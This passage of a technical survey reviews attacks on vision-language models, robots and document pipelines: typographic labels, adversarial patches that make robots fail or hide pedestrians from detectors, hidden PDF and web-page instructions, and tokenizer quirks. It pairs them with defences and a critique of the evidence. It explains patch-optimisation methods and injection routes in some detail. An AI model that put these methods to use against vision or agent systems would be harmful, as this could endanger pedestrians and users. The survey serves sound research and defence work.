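The three LLaVA models use the same encoder, but the largest was misled by the notes far less often than the others. The encoder's output must therefore contain enough information to identify most of the objects, and a stronger language model can use it. Part of the improvement over the encoder's own score may come from the patch embeddings, which the encoder test did not use. A large model can still be misled, since a Llama model with 90 billion parameters scored only 71%.

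All these models are now old, and the good results for GPT-4o and Claude come from a simple choice between two words. Each photograph also shows just one object and one note, whereas a real scene may contain many of each.

### A household robot that picks up the label

In *Not What You Asked For*, Iranmanesh and Liu (2026) tested whether a typographic error would carry through to a robot's actions. Their simulated robot had to find a named object in a furnished home, pick it up and carry it to a given place. A detector outlined the objects in view, and CLIP compared a crop of each one with the name of the goal. If the score exceeded 0.28, the robot recorded that object as its goal.

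In scenes without stickers, the goal scored between 0.28 and 0.30 and other objects between 0.17 and 0.25, so the threshold separated them. But a sticker with the goal's name on it scored in the same range as the goal. A threshold high enough to reject the sticker would also have made the robot reject the real object.

Without an attack, the robot found the right object and carried it to its destination in only 59 of 1,199 trials, and in 49 of those it failed to put the object down properly. Iranmanesh and Liu used these 59 trials because they could attribute any wrong choice in them to the sticker. They placed one sticker where the robot would pass it before reaching the real object.

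The robot picked up the wrong thing in 40 of the 59 trials, or 68%. In 37 of those trials, it picked up the sticker. In the other three, it picked up a knife in front of a partly hidden sticker, because the cropped image of the knife also contained the words. In the remaining 19 trials, the angle or an obstruction kept the sticker's score below the threshold.

The error lasted because the robot stored the label in a three-dimensional map and never checked it again. The planner worked correctly, but it relied on this false entry. In several trials, the robot scored the sticker early, explored for some seconds and then returned to pick it up.

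The 68% is weak evidence of how often an encoder's error would spread in household robots in general. The original robot relied on a detector that does not respond to written words, and Iranmanesh and Liu added CLIP to study the attack. They defend this choice by pointing to other robots that use CLIP, and they confirmed the misclassification on one of these, a navigation agent. The experiment is better evidence of how such an error can spread.

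Iranmanesh and Liu propose three safeguards but did not test them. The robot could confirm a label from several angles before storing it, treat any crop containing printed text as suspect, or classify the object again just before grasping it. Repeated checks would catch a sticker that was misleading from only one angle. They would help less if the sticker stayed readable, because the same encoder would probably give the sticker's label a high score again. Checking for printed text avoids that problem, but it would also flag the many household objects that have words on them.

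### Defences that stop an encoder from reading

Simple remedies have not worked well. When Westerhoff and colleagues added a warning about typographic attacks to the question, the models were about as vulnerable as before. The researchers also built a version of LLaVA with an encoder that had scored 75% on the photographs with notes, against 34% for LLaVA's usual encoder. The new model scored 45%, while the original scored 55%. The new model also did worse on clean photographs, so its encoder may have been a poor fit for the otherwise unchanged training recipe.

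Hufe and colleagues looked for the parts of CLIP that carry written words into its summary embedding. A layer's attention heads are parallel units that pass information between patches and into the summary. The researchers measured the share of each head's attention that went to patches containing text. A few heads in the second half of the network gave these patches an unusually large share, and the probes' accuracy at identifying the written word rose sharply after the layers containing those heads.

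The Dyslexify defence switches off these heads' contributions to the summary. It starts with the heads that attend most to text, keeps each change that improves accuracy on pictures with pasted words, and stops when accuracy on ordinary pictures would fall by a percentage point. In each of five encoders, it switched off 8 to 29 heads, at most 10% of the total. Accuracy rose by 17–22 percentage points on pictures with pasted words and changed by less than one point on the same kinds of pictures without added words.

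Accuracy falls much more on tasks that involve reading, and a test of object recognition alone would not have shown this drop. On a test of choosing the word in a picture from a short list, one encoder's accuracy fell from 66% to 36%, and the largest encoder's fell from 75% to 54%.

For some uses, resisting misleading text is worth losing some ability to read. Hufe and colleagues tested a CLIP-based model that classifies photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant. On one set of images, misleading text cut its accuracy from 84% to 62%, and the defence brought it back to 81%. Such a model has little need to read, but a shopping agent with the same defence might fail to read the price.

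Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, developed another way to find these heads. They sample random directions in each head's output and calculate how strongly the signal along each direction depends on attention to the text patches. They then switch off heads with unusually high average scores. The search uses 1,280 images and takes less than a minute.

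The table gives average accuracy over five encoders. Defense-Prefix, an earlier method, leaves the image encoder unchanged and adds a learned token to the candidate captions.

| Test | No defence | Defense-Prefix | Dyslexify | Concept localization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTA-100 (added words) | 55.1% | 63.6% | 67.0% | 71.7% |
| Disentangling (sticky notes) | 51.3% | 67.8% | 67.6% | 78.7% |
| PAINT (sticky notes) | 54.8% | 67.8% | 70.1% | 74.7% |
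| IN-100-Text (signs and other realistic text) | 57.7% | 70.1% | 72.8% | 77.0% |
| ImageNet-100 (ordinary pictures) | 81.5% | 81.4% | 81.3% | 81.0% |

Dyslexify used only a small sample of images in this comparison. Its full procedure did slightly better on the three tests with available results, but still worse than concept localization. Liu and colleagues measured how much their method reduced performance on ordinary object recognition (0.2–0.9 points) and on questions about clean pictures. They did not run a separate reading test like Hufe and colleagues', so their method may reduce performance more than the last row shows.

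Neither method has been shown to protect full vision-language models well. Hufe and colleagues acknowledge that Dyslexify protects only the summary embedding, so the word can still reach models such as LLaVA through the patch embeddings. Liu and colleagues switched off the chosen heads for all patches in seven recent open models. Accuracy on questions about pictures with misleading text rose by at most 1.7 points. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, it rose from 70.1% to 71.7%. Other heads may still carry the word, or the language model may cause much of the remaining error.

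Hufe and colleagues also tried a simpler method, using a text detector to find the words in a picture and blurring them before the encoder processed it. This beat Dyslexify on pasted words for all five encoders, while accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed within 0.3 points. The detector has to run on every picture, and the method only works if it finds the text. But because the blurring changes the picture itself, it also keeps the words out of the patch embeddings. An agent could use the blurred copy to identify objects and the original to read text.

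A more flexible encoder might avoid the need for two copies. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) describes an encoder that takes a written instruction along with the picture. It can embed either the text or the object, and an instruction to ignore text makes it more resistant to typographic attacks. The system still has to determine whether a task requires the text or the object, and buying the right product at the right price requires both.

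### Obeying a text that the model has read correctly

Words in a scene can also change a system's behaviour even when it has perceived everything correctly. In *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems*, Han, Wu and Chen (2026) added text to road scenes that described a dilemma and asked for a lengthy analysis of it. The models had only been asked to choose a driving action, but they also produced the analysis. The strongest text made one model take almost seven times as long to respond, and a physically printed text slowed responses by a factor of up to 4.7. A vehicle that brakes several seconds late could be dangerous even if it has identified every object.

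In this case the encoder captured the words in the scene correctly, but the language model mistook them for instructions from its operator. A sharper encoder would make such an attack easier, because the model could read the text from further away.

Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026), in *Reading Between the Pixels*, studied how the legibility of text in an image affects whether models follow it. They rendered 1,000 harmful requests as images of text, asked four models to follow the instructions in each image, and counted an attempt as successful if the model complied. They varied the font size from 6 to 28 pixels and, in a separate test, blurred, rotated or otherwise degraded the images.

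They also measured the distance between each picture's embedding and the embedding of the same request as plain text, using two embedding models. With one, a CLIP-style model, the average distance fell from 1.265 at a font size of 6 pixels to 1.090 at 28 pixels, which corresponds to a rise in cosine similarity from about 0.20 to 0.41. Across the font sizes, smaller distances went with higher attack success rates, with correlations between −0.71 and −0.93 depending on the models compared.

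The table shows success rates for some of these conditions. The blurred and rotated texts were 20 pixels high, and the unaltered 20-pixel text comes from the same test.

| Condition | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mistral Large 3 | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6-pixel text | 0.3% | 1.2% | 15.0% | 23.9% |
| 20-pixel text | 6.0% | 18.0% | 74.5% | 43.4% |
| Rotated by 30° | 6.1% | 8.3% | 37.7% | 24.9% |
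| Heavily blurred | 2.7% | 0.7% | 26.7% | 25.2% |

Much of the correlation probably reflects whether the models could read the text. Between 12 and 28 pixels, the CLIP-style distance kept falling, but the success rates hardly changed. Distance also doesn't explain why a model obeys one legible request and refuses another. When given to GPT-4o as images, requests written with one attack method never succeeded despite having the smallest average distance, while those written with another had a larger distance and succeeded 38% of the time.

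Once the text was legible, Mistral complied with about three-quarters of the requests and GPT-4o with fewer than a tenth. GPT-4o complied with 36% of the same requests when it received them as ordinary text. The attack requires the model to read the text, but whether the model then complies depends largely on how its developers trained it to respond.

When a full model calls a clock a taxi because of a note reading "taxi", the wrong answer alone may not show whether its encoder represented the scene badly or its language model took the note as a hint about the expected answer. Asking the model to describe the object and, separately, to copy out any text can help distinguish these failures. If it describes a clock and copies the word "taxi" correctly, the information needed for the right answer has reached the language model.

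Blurring the text or switching off text-reading heads suits cases where a word distorts the classification of an object. Where the system instead obeys the text, developers can train the language model to treat words in a scene as information about the scene, and require the user's approval before the system acts on an instruction it finds there. Both measures also apply to instructions hidden in documents and web pages. Blurring would also stop the system from obeying the text, but an agent that works from screenshots couldn't do most of its job with the text blurred.

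### Text that people can read and models miss

Developers can also scan images for planted instructions, as Anthropic does with screenshots, but the scanner must be able to read them. *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability with 300 images that each contain two texts in the same place. Thin, sharp outlines form one text and soft shading forms the other. In one image, the outlines read "SORRY ROBOT" and the shading reads "HAPPY HUMAN".

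At 512×512 pixels, ten volunteers read both texts correctly in 96% of the images. Six recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.6 Flash, read the outlined text in 80–99.7% of cases. They read the shaded text in at most 1%, even when the prompt said there were two layers and explained how to find the second. Given that prompt, some models produced a second text, but it was usually unrelated to the real one.

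When the researchers shrank the images to 64×64 pixels, the outlines disappeared for both people and models, and the models read the shaded text in 94–100% of cases. So the models can read soft lettering, but not while sharp lettering covers it. A few answers to the larger images contained some correct letters from the shading, which suggests that the models picked up part of the shaded text. These models' internals are not public, so the test can't show whether the encoder or the language model lost the rest.

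The images use one lettering style and only English words, and other combinations of text may be easier to separate. At least for this style, a scanner that processed both the original and a small copy of every image would probably find both texts. As with zooming in, this would have to be a fixed rule.

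## Tests of adversarial patches on detectors and robots

An adversarial patch is a visible pattern, confined to one area, that someone computes to make a model err. Like a typographic label, it works when printed and placed in front of a camera, but it doesn't have to mean anything to a person.

Brown and colleagues at Google introduced adversarial patches in their 2017 paper *Adversarial Patch*. Their printed sticker, placed beside a banana, made an image classifier label the scene as a toaster.

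### How one pattern works in many views

A printed pattern looks different to a camera when the camera moves, the paper tilts or the light changes. A pattern computed for one exact view may stop working when it turns by a few degrees, so researchers compute a single pattern to work across many views.

In each round, a program takes a sample of scenes and draws a random position, angle and brightness for each. It pastes the pattern into each scene accordingly, runs the model, and calculates how each pixel of the pattern should change to make the model err more. It then averages these changes and applies them. Changes that help in one view but hurt in others largely cancel out. In symbols, the attacker looks for the pattern p that makes

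E[ J( paste(p, x, t) ) ]

as large as possible. Here x is a random scene, t is a random transformation of the pattern, J measures the model's error, and E is the average over scenes and transformations. The method is known as expectation over transformation.

Suppose one pattern always works at one angle but only 5% of the time at nineteen others, while a second works 70% of the time at each of the twenty. Their average success rates are about 10% and 70%, so the method favours the second.

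The average can include quite realistic geometry. In *One Patch, Many Policies*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) simulated a 25 cm square sheet lying on a table. Their program projected the sheet into two camera views with the correct perspective and removed any part hidden behind an object. It also varied the sheet's rotation, brightness and contrast. Researchers need separate tests to show that a patch works under conditions they left out of the average.

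### Hiding a person from a detector

An object detector draws boxes around the things it finds in a picture and gives each box a label and a confidence score. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé showed in 2019 that a person could hide from such a detector by holding a printed patch about 40 cm square in front of their body. Their program adjusted the patch's pattern to lower the detector's score for whether an object was present.

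The patch only has to lower the detector's score for the person below the system's cutoff. If the system discards every box with a score below 0.5, for example, lowering the score from 0.8 to 0.4 is enough. A score of 0.4 is still some evidence of a person, but the later parts of the system never receive it.

Hiding an object from the detector is the clearest case of an inherited blind spot. If a planner receives only a list of detected objects, and a street with a hidden pedestrian produces the same list as an empty street, the two streets are merged inputs that the planner cannot tell apart. A misread input still gives the planner some useful information. If it receives "toaster, 12 metres ahead", the label is false, but the planner can still brake for the object.

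A tracker, which links detections from one frame to the next, can bridge a short gap in detections by assuming that a person it was tracking is still there. This doesn't help if the patch hides the person from the first frame, and a tracker that receives no new detections will eventually drop the person. A planner that also received low-scoring boxes or readings from another sensor would have more evidence that the person is there.

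### A universal patch for robots

Vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction and produce robot movements, usually without first producing a list of objects. OpenVLA, an open model of this type, passes each image through two encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP, and a connector feeds their output to a language model that determines the movement. Most of the tests below use LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as putting a tin of soup in a basket, and measure the share of tasks the robot completes.

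Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, looked for one patch that would work across tasks and models. They computed it on OpenVLA, without using the target models, and it covered about 5% of the image. They optimized the patch mainly to push the connector's output away from its value for the unpatched image. They also optimized it to draw the language model's attention and to make its embedding resemble command words such as "put" and "open".

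The patch was also tested on OpenVLA-OFT, a retrained version of OpenVLA, and on π0, which has a different design and training history. The table shows the share of simulated tasks completed.

| Target model | No patch | Patch computed from simulated scenes | Patch computed from real scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, one model for all tasks | 98.3% | 5.8% | 40.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, one model per task group | 97.0% | 43.5% | 61.5% |
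| π0 | 92.0% | 86.0% | 83.5% |

In the last column, which the study calls "physical", only the pictures used to compute the patch came from real robots. In a separate test on a real robot, the patch made all nine runs fail, three for each of three tasks. With so few runs, the robot's true success rate with the patch could still plausibly be as high as about 28%.

The attack transferred mostly because it disturbed the encoder and connector. When Lu, Yu and colleagues left that part out of the calculation, the robot's task success rate with the real-scene patch rose from 61.5% to 85.8%. Leaving out either the attention part or the command-word part changed the rate by at most two points. Since OpenVLA-OFT starts from OpenVLA's weights, the attack probably exploits features that retraining left largely intact.

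Using a different model from the one a patch was computed on may be a weaker defence than the small effect on π0 suggests. Liu, Lin and colleagues computed a patch on FastWAM, another robot model, and placed it under the object that the robot had to move. The patch reduced π0's success rate from 93% to 24%, while a random pattern of the same size reduced it to 76%. When they recomputed Lu, Yu and colleagues' type of patch on FastWAM and placed it in the same way, π0's success rate fell to 49%.

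Much of the difference comes from where the patch is placed. When Liu, Lin and colleagues put their own patch at three fixed places on the table, π0's success rate was 50–77%. In tasks with two objects to move, they put the patch under the second object. The robot still handled the first object correctly in 253 of the 290 failed runs, so the patch mostly disrupted only the handling of the object above it.

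Wang, Li and Xu (2026), in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, examined how such patches change the encoder's output. One attack was designed only to make the robot's movements wrong, but it also made the embeddings at the patch resemble those of a robot arm. Another attack made the embeddings of the real arm less arm-like. Adding a second, ordinary-looking arm to the picture cut OpenVLA's success rate to between 1% and 7%, depending on the task group. In these cases the model misreads its input, either registering an arm in the wrong place or failing to register its own.

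The robot can also locate its arm using sensors that measure the positions of its joints. Wang, Li and Xu used these readings to calculate where the arm should appear in the image, then compared this with where the encoder's output placed it. When the two disagreed, the system suppressed the suspicious part of the image. A real arm completed 19 of 20 runs without a patch, 5 of 20 with one, and 16 of 20 with the patch and this defence. The check would not detect a patch that changed only how the model perceived the object to be grasped, because the joint sensors provide no information about that object.

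### Less information and more natural patterns

Many attacks assume that the attacker can study complete recordings of the robot's task. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that uses only the first 10 to 40 frames of a run. It places the patch where the model's attention is strongest, then adjusts the patch to move attention away from the objects named in the instruction and to bend the arm's path.

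Under attack, OpenVLA completed 19% of simulated tasks with 30 frames and 41% with only 10. Hume, a model with a different design, completed about 16% with 30 frames. In other studies, OpenVLA completed about 76.5% of these tasks without a patch, so its 81% failure rate with 30 frames includes some runs that would have failed anyway.

The attack needs less footage, but it still requires information from inside the model, including its attention. Computing a patch also took about 50 seconds on a powerful graphics processor. *Beyond Patch Removal* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives a control rate of 20 steps per second for OpenVLA-OFT, and at that rate the longest run allowed in LIBERO lasts only 26 seconds. A simulator can be paused while the patch is computed, but a real attacker would probably have to wait until the robot repeated the task to use it.

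Wang, Han and colleagues also tested a printed patch, 18 cm square, on a real arm running OpenVLA. The arm's success rate fell from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another, with 50 runs in each condition. These results are much stronger evidence of a physical effect than nine runs, but the test compared the patch only with an empty space, not with a harmless print.

Most computed patches look like coloured noise, which a person in the room might notice. *Hidden in Plain Sight: Diffusion-Based Unrestricted Robotic Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2026) introduces DURA, a method that starts with a harmless picture. DURA adds some noise to a compressed form of the picture, then uses an image generator to remove the noise in small steps. After each step, it adjusts the picture towards making the robot perform a chosen action, such as standing still.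 The generator keeps the result looking like an ordinary picture.

DURA can calculate the nudges from the model's internals or estimate them by trying many variants and observing the robot's actions. The second method used 2,048 trials in each of 100 rounds, or about 205,000 per patch. These are the shares of simulated tasks completed:

| Model | No patch | Harmless patch | DURA with access to internals | DURA with access to actions only |
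|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 60.5% | 0% | 14.0% |
| π0-FAST | 85.5% | 79.2% | 0% | 0% |

The harmless patch lowered OpenVLA's success by 16 points, so only the rest of the drop is due to the computed pattern. DURA's patches scored as more natural than earlier ones on automatic measures of image quality, but people might still notice them.

A printed DURA patch interrupted a real robot arm as it was putting a slice of bread in a basket. The arm stopped when the patch was in view, continued when the researchers removed it, and stopped again when they put it back. This was a demonstration, with no count of successes and failures.

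### Effects that remain after the patch is gone

Removing a patch restores the picture but doesn't undo the movements the robot has already made. Wu and colleagues measured this with OpenVLA-OFT in simulation, digitally pasting a patch into both camera images. They waited until the patch had clearly begun to change the robot's movements, left it there for a set time, removed it, and let the same model continue.

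After two more seconds under the patch, the robot went on to complete 36.2% of the longer tasks, compared with 95.7% after two seconds with a random pattern. Wu and colleagues also gave the robot movement errors of the same size as those the patch caused. It completed 89.9% of tasks when the errors pointed in random directions and 87.0% when they all pointed the same way. The patch therefore left the robot in positions harder to recover from than the size or persistence of the errors alone would explain.

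The damage was seldom dramatic. No object left the workspace, and the failed runs ended because the robot ran out of steps. With more steps, it might have completed some of them. The arm in the DURA demonstration could continue after the patch was gone, perhaps because it had stood still and had little to undo.

A monitor that took two seconds to detect such a patch would therefore be too late for most of these runs, even if it could remove the patch immediately. Wu and colleagues also trained a version of the model to cope with a patch that stayed in view. Switching to this version 0.4 seconds after the patch appeared raised the success rate on the longer tasks from the original model's 7.7% to 47.4%. Switching after two seconds raised it to only 20.5%.

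### A defence with a guarantee

A defence that works against known patches may fail against new ones. *CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents a defence with a proof that covers any patch up to a fixed size, whatever its pattern.

CertVLA covers parts of the picture with square masks. Because the patch's position is unknown, the masks overlap enough that at least one will cover the patch completely. If masks M pixels wide are placed every s pixels, this works for patches up to M − s + 1 pixels wide. For example, masks 75 pixels wide placed every 38 pixels can cover any patch up to 38 pixels wide.

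The model first computes a movement from the picture with one mask applied. It then adds each mask in the set in turn and computes the movement again. If every result is close enough to the first one, the first movement is certified and the robot carries it out. At least one of the added masks must have covered the patch, so the certified movement is close to one the model would have chosen with the patch masked out.

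This holds even if the attacker knows the defence and moves the patch during the run. The patch must fit within the size limit in each camera image, and the proof does not cover several patches spread across the image. One setting tested in CertVLA limits the patch to 38 pixels per side, about 3% of the area of a 224-pixel image. The 50-pixel patch from *When Robots Obey the Patch* would exceed that limit.

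The certificate doesn't guarantee that the robot will complete its task. A mask may hide the object the robot needs, and the movements may then agree but still be wrong. Guaranteeing task success requires the further assumption that movements this close to the masked predictions always lead to success.

Lu, Peng and colleagues used unattacked runs to calibrate how much the movements may differ for a run to be certified. In the main tests, they set this tolerance so that up to half of new unattacked runs could fail certification. A looser tolerance would certify more runs but allow larger differences between movements.

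In simulated patch attacks with the defence on, OpenVLA-OFT completed 94% of tasks, all with a certificate for the whole run. π0 completed 83.5%, but only 61.8% with a certificate. On a real robot, a newer model, π0.5, succeeded in nine of ten runs without a patch, four with a patch, and six with a patch and the defence. Only three of those six had a certificate, and the improvement from four to six could easily be due to chance.

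The defence also requires far more computation. With 64 masks, each decision takes at least 66 predictions if the first mask passes and up to 4,161 if none does, whereas an undefended robot needs one. Wang, Li and Xu cite these repeated predictions as a major drawback. Masking also removes useful parts of the picture, and success fell as the masks grew larger.

### Distance, cameras and weather

The physical tests took place in robot workspaces, with patches that were large in the camera's view. If a 224-pixel-wide image covers one metre of a table, an 18 cm patch is about 40 pixels wide and fills 3% of the image. At twice the distance, it is 20 pixels wide and fills 0.8%. DURA's patches had a modest effect at 1% of the image or less, but at 2% they made 77% of runs fail. At ten times the original distance, a patch would have to be 1.8 metres wide to fill 3%. A sharper camera helps the attacker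 only if the system doesn't shrink the image before the encoder processes it.

Cameras and printers also alter the pattern. Wang, Han and colleagues found that blurring or compressing the simulated images lowered the failure rate only from 81% to 79–80%, so a slightly blurry lens may offer little protection. Rain, fog and low sun can hide parts of a pattern or change its contrast unevenly, and the averages used to compute these patches did not include such effects. An attacker could include them, so one patch's failure in bad weather does not show that others would fail too.

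Tests at a fixed distance leave out how the view changes as a vehicle approaches. A pattern that hides a pedestrian at 40 metres may stop working at 20, which could still leave time to brake. Success rates for single images don't show how many frames in a row a detector misses the pedestrian, or whether it detects the pedestrian in time for the vehicle to brake.

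## Tests of the text path: extraction and tokenization

Words in a picture go through the image encoder. Other text goes through an extractor, which pulls the characters out of a web page, PDF or office document, and then through a tokenizer. Either can give the language model something different from what a person sees on the page.

### Text that was never on the page

A PDF contains instructions for drawing the page and text that software can search and copy, and this text can differ from what the page shows. Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, gave two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, an algebra quiz with five problems and an optional challenge, and asked for a complete answer sheet. A second version looked the same when printed, but its extractable text also contained a sixth problem, t² − 11t + 24 = 0. Both assistants solved the sixth problem when given the second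 version, correctly finding the roots 3 and 8, and neither added a problem when given the first.

Both assistants wrote in their answer sheets that the problem was in the file's text but not on the printed page, so they must have had some evidence of what the page looked like. Neither visibly followed a separate hidden request to identify its provider and version, but the hidden text did change what they treated as the assignment.

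*Hidden prompts in web content* (Saxton, 2026) describes a similar test with a fake council page about bin collections. The page contained six instructions for AI assistants, five hidden from human readers and one in a visible note. Four reached the model as ordinary text, including three of the hidden ones. The extractor kept the words of those three but ignored the styling that hid them. Saxton asked about the bins through three routes. Each time, the system gave the correct price of £52, listed the four instructions as untrusted and carried out none of them.

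Howard's four answer sheets show that unprinted text can reach an assistant and add to its work, and Saxton's page shows that a model can recognise such text and ignore it. Neither experiment had enough runs to give a useful failure rate. Howard ran each assistant once per version. Saxton did three runs, and a system that obeyed a hidden instruction in 63% of runs would still have a 5% chance of passing all three.

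Saxton doesn't rely on the model's judgement either. Once any part of the system has read a web page, a separate program stops that part from writing files, sending messages or running commands. This would not have stopped every instruction, because one asked the model to tell the user that the subscription was free, which requires no tool.

### How often extraction changes a document

A larger study, *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (Li, 2026), tested ten widely used extractors on Word, Excel and PowerPoint files. At least one extractor returned text from 19 kinds of places that a reader does not normally see, and at least one left out text from 12 kinds of places that a reader does see.

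Some omissions cause different documents to produce the same extracted text. One test document was a manual that gave the maximum safe pressure, 80 psi, in its footer. An extractor that returns only the body text would give the same output if the footer read 800 psi.

An extractor can also misrepresent visible content. One of Li's spreadsheets stored a total of 1,000,000 but displayed it as $1,000, because the cell's format showed figures in thousands. Six of the seven extractors that handle spreadsheets returned 1,000,000. Li gave this text to three current models, and all of them reported the larger figure in every trial. One model checked the total against the individual items, which added up because the extractor had ignored their format too.

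Extracted text can differ from what a reader sees even without an attacker. In a sample of 917 real spreadsheets, mostly from government sources, 7% displayed a value that differed materially from the stored one. Several extractors drop footers, which appeared in 56% of the Word documents.

Li then made five kinds of misleading document and tried them on eight chat assistants and coding agents. None of the documents contained instructions to the model. The systems gave the misleading answer without a warning in 64% of 400 trials, and each of the eight failed every trial with at least one kind of document. Products from the same company differed greatly. The Claude chat assistant failed in 80% of trials and Claude Code in 24%, mainly because Claude Code unpacked the files and inspected their parts.

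Liu and Ming (2026), in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, found much the same with PDFs. They identified 25 ways in which a PDF's extracted text can differ from its visible page, and each of the seven commercial services they tested failed on between 12 and 21 of them. A service counted as failing if it gave the wrong answer at least once in ten calls, but most failures occurred in at least eight. Three Anthropic models of different sizes failed on the same 15. GPT-5.4 failed on 21 through OpenAI's own interface but on 17 through Microsoft's Azure. How a file reaches the model therefore seems to matter more than which model reads it.

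Processing an image of each page avoids most of these problems, but it costs more. Gemini's web chat was vulnerable to none of the 25 with documents of up to 80 pages, which suggests that it worked from page images. At 120 pages it was vulnerable to 21, and the user got no notice of the change.

A faster repair is to apply the document format's own display rules. Li's program, Prism, does this for Word and Excel files in about half a millisecond per document. It recovered what a reader would see in all 28 additional test documents, which covered four of the five kinds of attack. When the order of the text depends on the layout, as on most slides, Prism has to render the document, which takes about 12 seconds.

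### How a tokenizer cuts a word

After extraction, most models use subword tokenization, which turns a common word into one token and a rarer word into several. In the usual method, byte-pair encoding, the vocabulary starts with single characters or bytes. A program finds the pair of neighbouring pieces that occurs most often in a large sample of text and adds the joined piece to the vocabulary. It repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a planned size, such as the 128,256 entries of Llama 3.1. The tokenizer then tokenizes new text by making the same joins in the same order, so a given text always gets the same tokens.

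The vocabulary usually allows other cuts as well. Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, give the example of "revolution", with a small vocabulary that contains all the single letters, "re", "ol", "ution" and the whole word. Two of the possible cuts are:

- revolution
- re + v + ol + ution

Both spell the same word, but the language model receives one number for the first and four different numbers for the second. This vocabulary allows nine ways to split the word in all, so a text with ten such words could be split in about 3.5 billion ways.

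A typing error can make the tokenizer split a word in an unfamiliar way. If someone types "revolutiom", the tokens "revolution" and "ution" no longer match, so this vocabulary splits the word into re + v + ol + u + t + i + o + m. One familiar token becomes eight, in an order the model has rarely received. A real vocabulary would probably need fewer tokens, but the change would be similar.

In *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) found that changing a given share of characters altered the token sequence 4–10 times as much as dropping the same share of words. Part of this gap arises because changing 10% of characters at random affects about 41% of five-letter words, while dropping 10% of words leaves the rest intact. Nine sentence-embedding models got worse at almost the same rate when words were dropped, but at quite different rates when characters were changed.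 Models that shared a tokenizer differed much less.

### Fourteen models that differ only in their tokenizer

Commercial models differ in so many ways that we can learn little about their tokenizers by comparing them. For *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026) therefore trained 14 models of about a billion parameters that shared the same design, data sources and starting values but each used a different existing tokenizer. They wrote simple questions that most of the models could answer, such as what the capital of France is, and had native speakers of five languages alter the questions in realistic ways.

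The table shows what share of its original accuracy each model lost on the altered questions. "Noise" includes typing errors, scanning errors and missing spaces. "Styled letters" are special characters that look like letters in bold, in circles or in other styles. The average covers all 11 groups of alterations in the study.

| Tokenizer | Noise, English | Noise, other languages | Styled letters | Average |
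|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokenMonster | 10% | 18% | 51% | 17% |
| ByT5 (single bytes) | 14% | 18% | 53% | 22% |
| XGLM | 12% | 22% | 11% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 16% | 19% | 55% | 24% |
| Llama 3.2 | 15% | 24% | 59% | 26% |
| Tekken (Mistral) | 14% | 21% | 54% | 27% |

The tokenizer alone made a measurable difference, but 13 of the 14 averages fell between 22% and 27%. The exception, TokenMonster, has only 32,000 entries, all learned from English text. Altıntaş and colleagues suggest that it did well because it gives a word fewer different token sequences, whereas many tokenizers have separate tokens for "hello" with and without a space before it. But the TokenMonster model was less accurate on the unaltered questions.

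A larger model did not help much. With the Llama 3.2 tokenizer, models with 300 million and one billion parameters both lost 26% of their accuracy, and a model with seven billion lost 22%.

### Does a tokenizer merge inputs?

With most of these tokenizers, a program can turn the tokens back into exactly the original text, so two different texts never get the same tokens. An image encoder, in contrast, can merge different pictures.

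The exceptions come mainly from steps that clean up the text before the tokenizer splits it. XGLM's tokenizer converts styled letters to plain ones, which is why the model lost so little accuracy on them. The same step converts a superscript 2 to an ordinary 2, so "10²" and "102" become identical. The tokenizer also reduces line breaks and repeated spaces to a single space. Indentation in Python determines which lines belong to a loop, so two programs that do different things can become the same input. Other tokenizers lose characters missing from their vocabulary. The one for mBERT, an older multilingual model, replaces them with an "unknown" token.

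A search engine should probably treat bold and plain letters alike, but a model that checks equations needs the superscript.

A reversible tokenizer creates the opposite problem, because many token sequences can represent the same text. Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem is about token sequences, so two ways of splitting the same word into tokens will almost certainly produce different internal states. The model has to learn from its training data that both splits mean the same thing.

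### Edits that exist only in the tokens

Ayoobi, Armstrong and Mukherjee (2026), in *Say Anything but This*, found signs that models do not always learn that different tokens can spell the same word. They marked about 5% of the words in news articles with brackets and asked open models to replace only those words. In more than 11,000 attempts, the models sometimes produced different tokens that spelled the original word. In one case, "unbelievable" went in as the single token 66917 and came out as the tokens 602, 8145 and 179086, which spell "un", "bel" and "ievable". The researchers call these phantom edits because they change the tokens without changing the text.

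Larger models were not consistently better at the task. Blocking the tokens involved reduced phantom edits to between 0% and 5% of attempts, and most models also left fewer words unchanged. The models could therefore often find a real replacement when the easier option was unavailable.

Ayoobi and colleagues conclude that the models mistake a new token sequence for a new word. The brackets may explain some cases more simply. In a test with one model, 72% of the phantom edits replaced a single token with another single token, often the same word with or without a space before it. A word just after a bracket has no space before it, so a model that copied the word and dropped the bracket could produce a different token. That would still be a failure to replace the word, but it wouldn't be evidence of confusion about tokens. This explanation doesn't fit "unbelievable", where the model replaced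 one token with three.

### Tokens that a model has hardly learned

A model can also have a token in its vocabulary but have learned little about it. Researchers call tokens that cause erratic answers glitch tokens, and *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) attributes them to tokens occurring too rarely in the training data. Byte-pair encoding can produce such tokens as by-products of building longer ones. For example, the vocabulary of Qwen3.8-27B includes "rastructure" as a step towards "Infrastructure", but few texts contain that fragment on its own.

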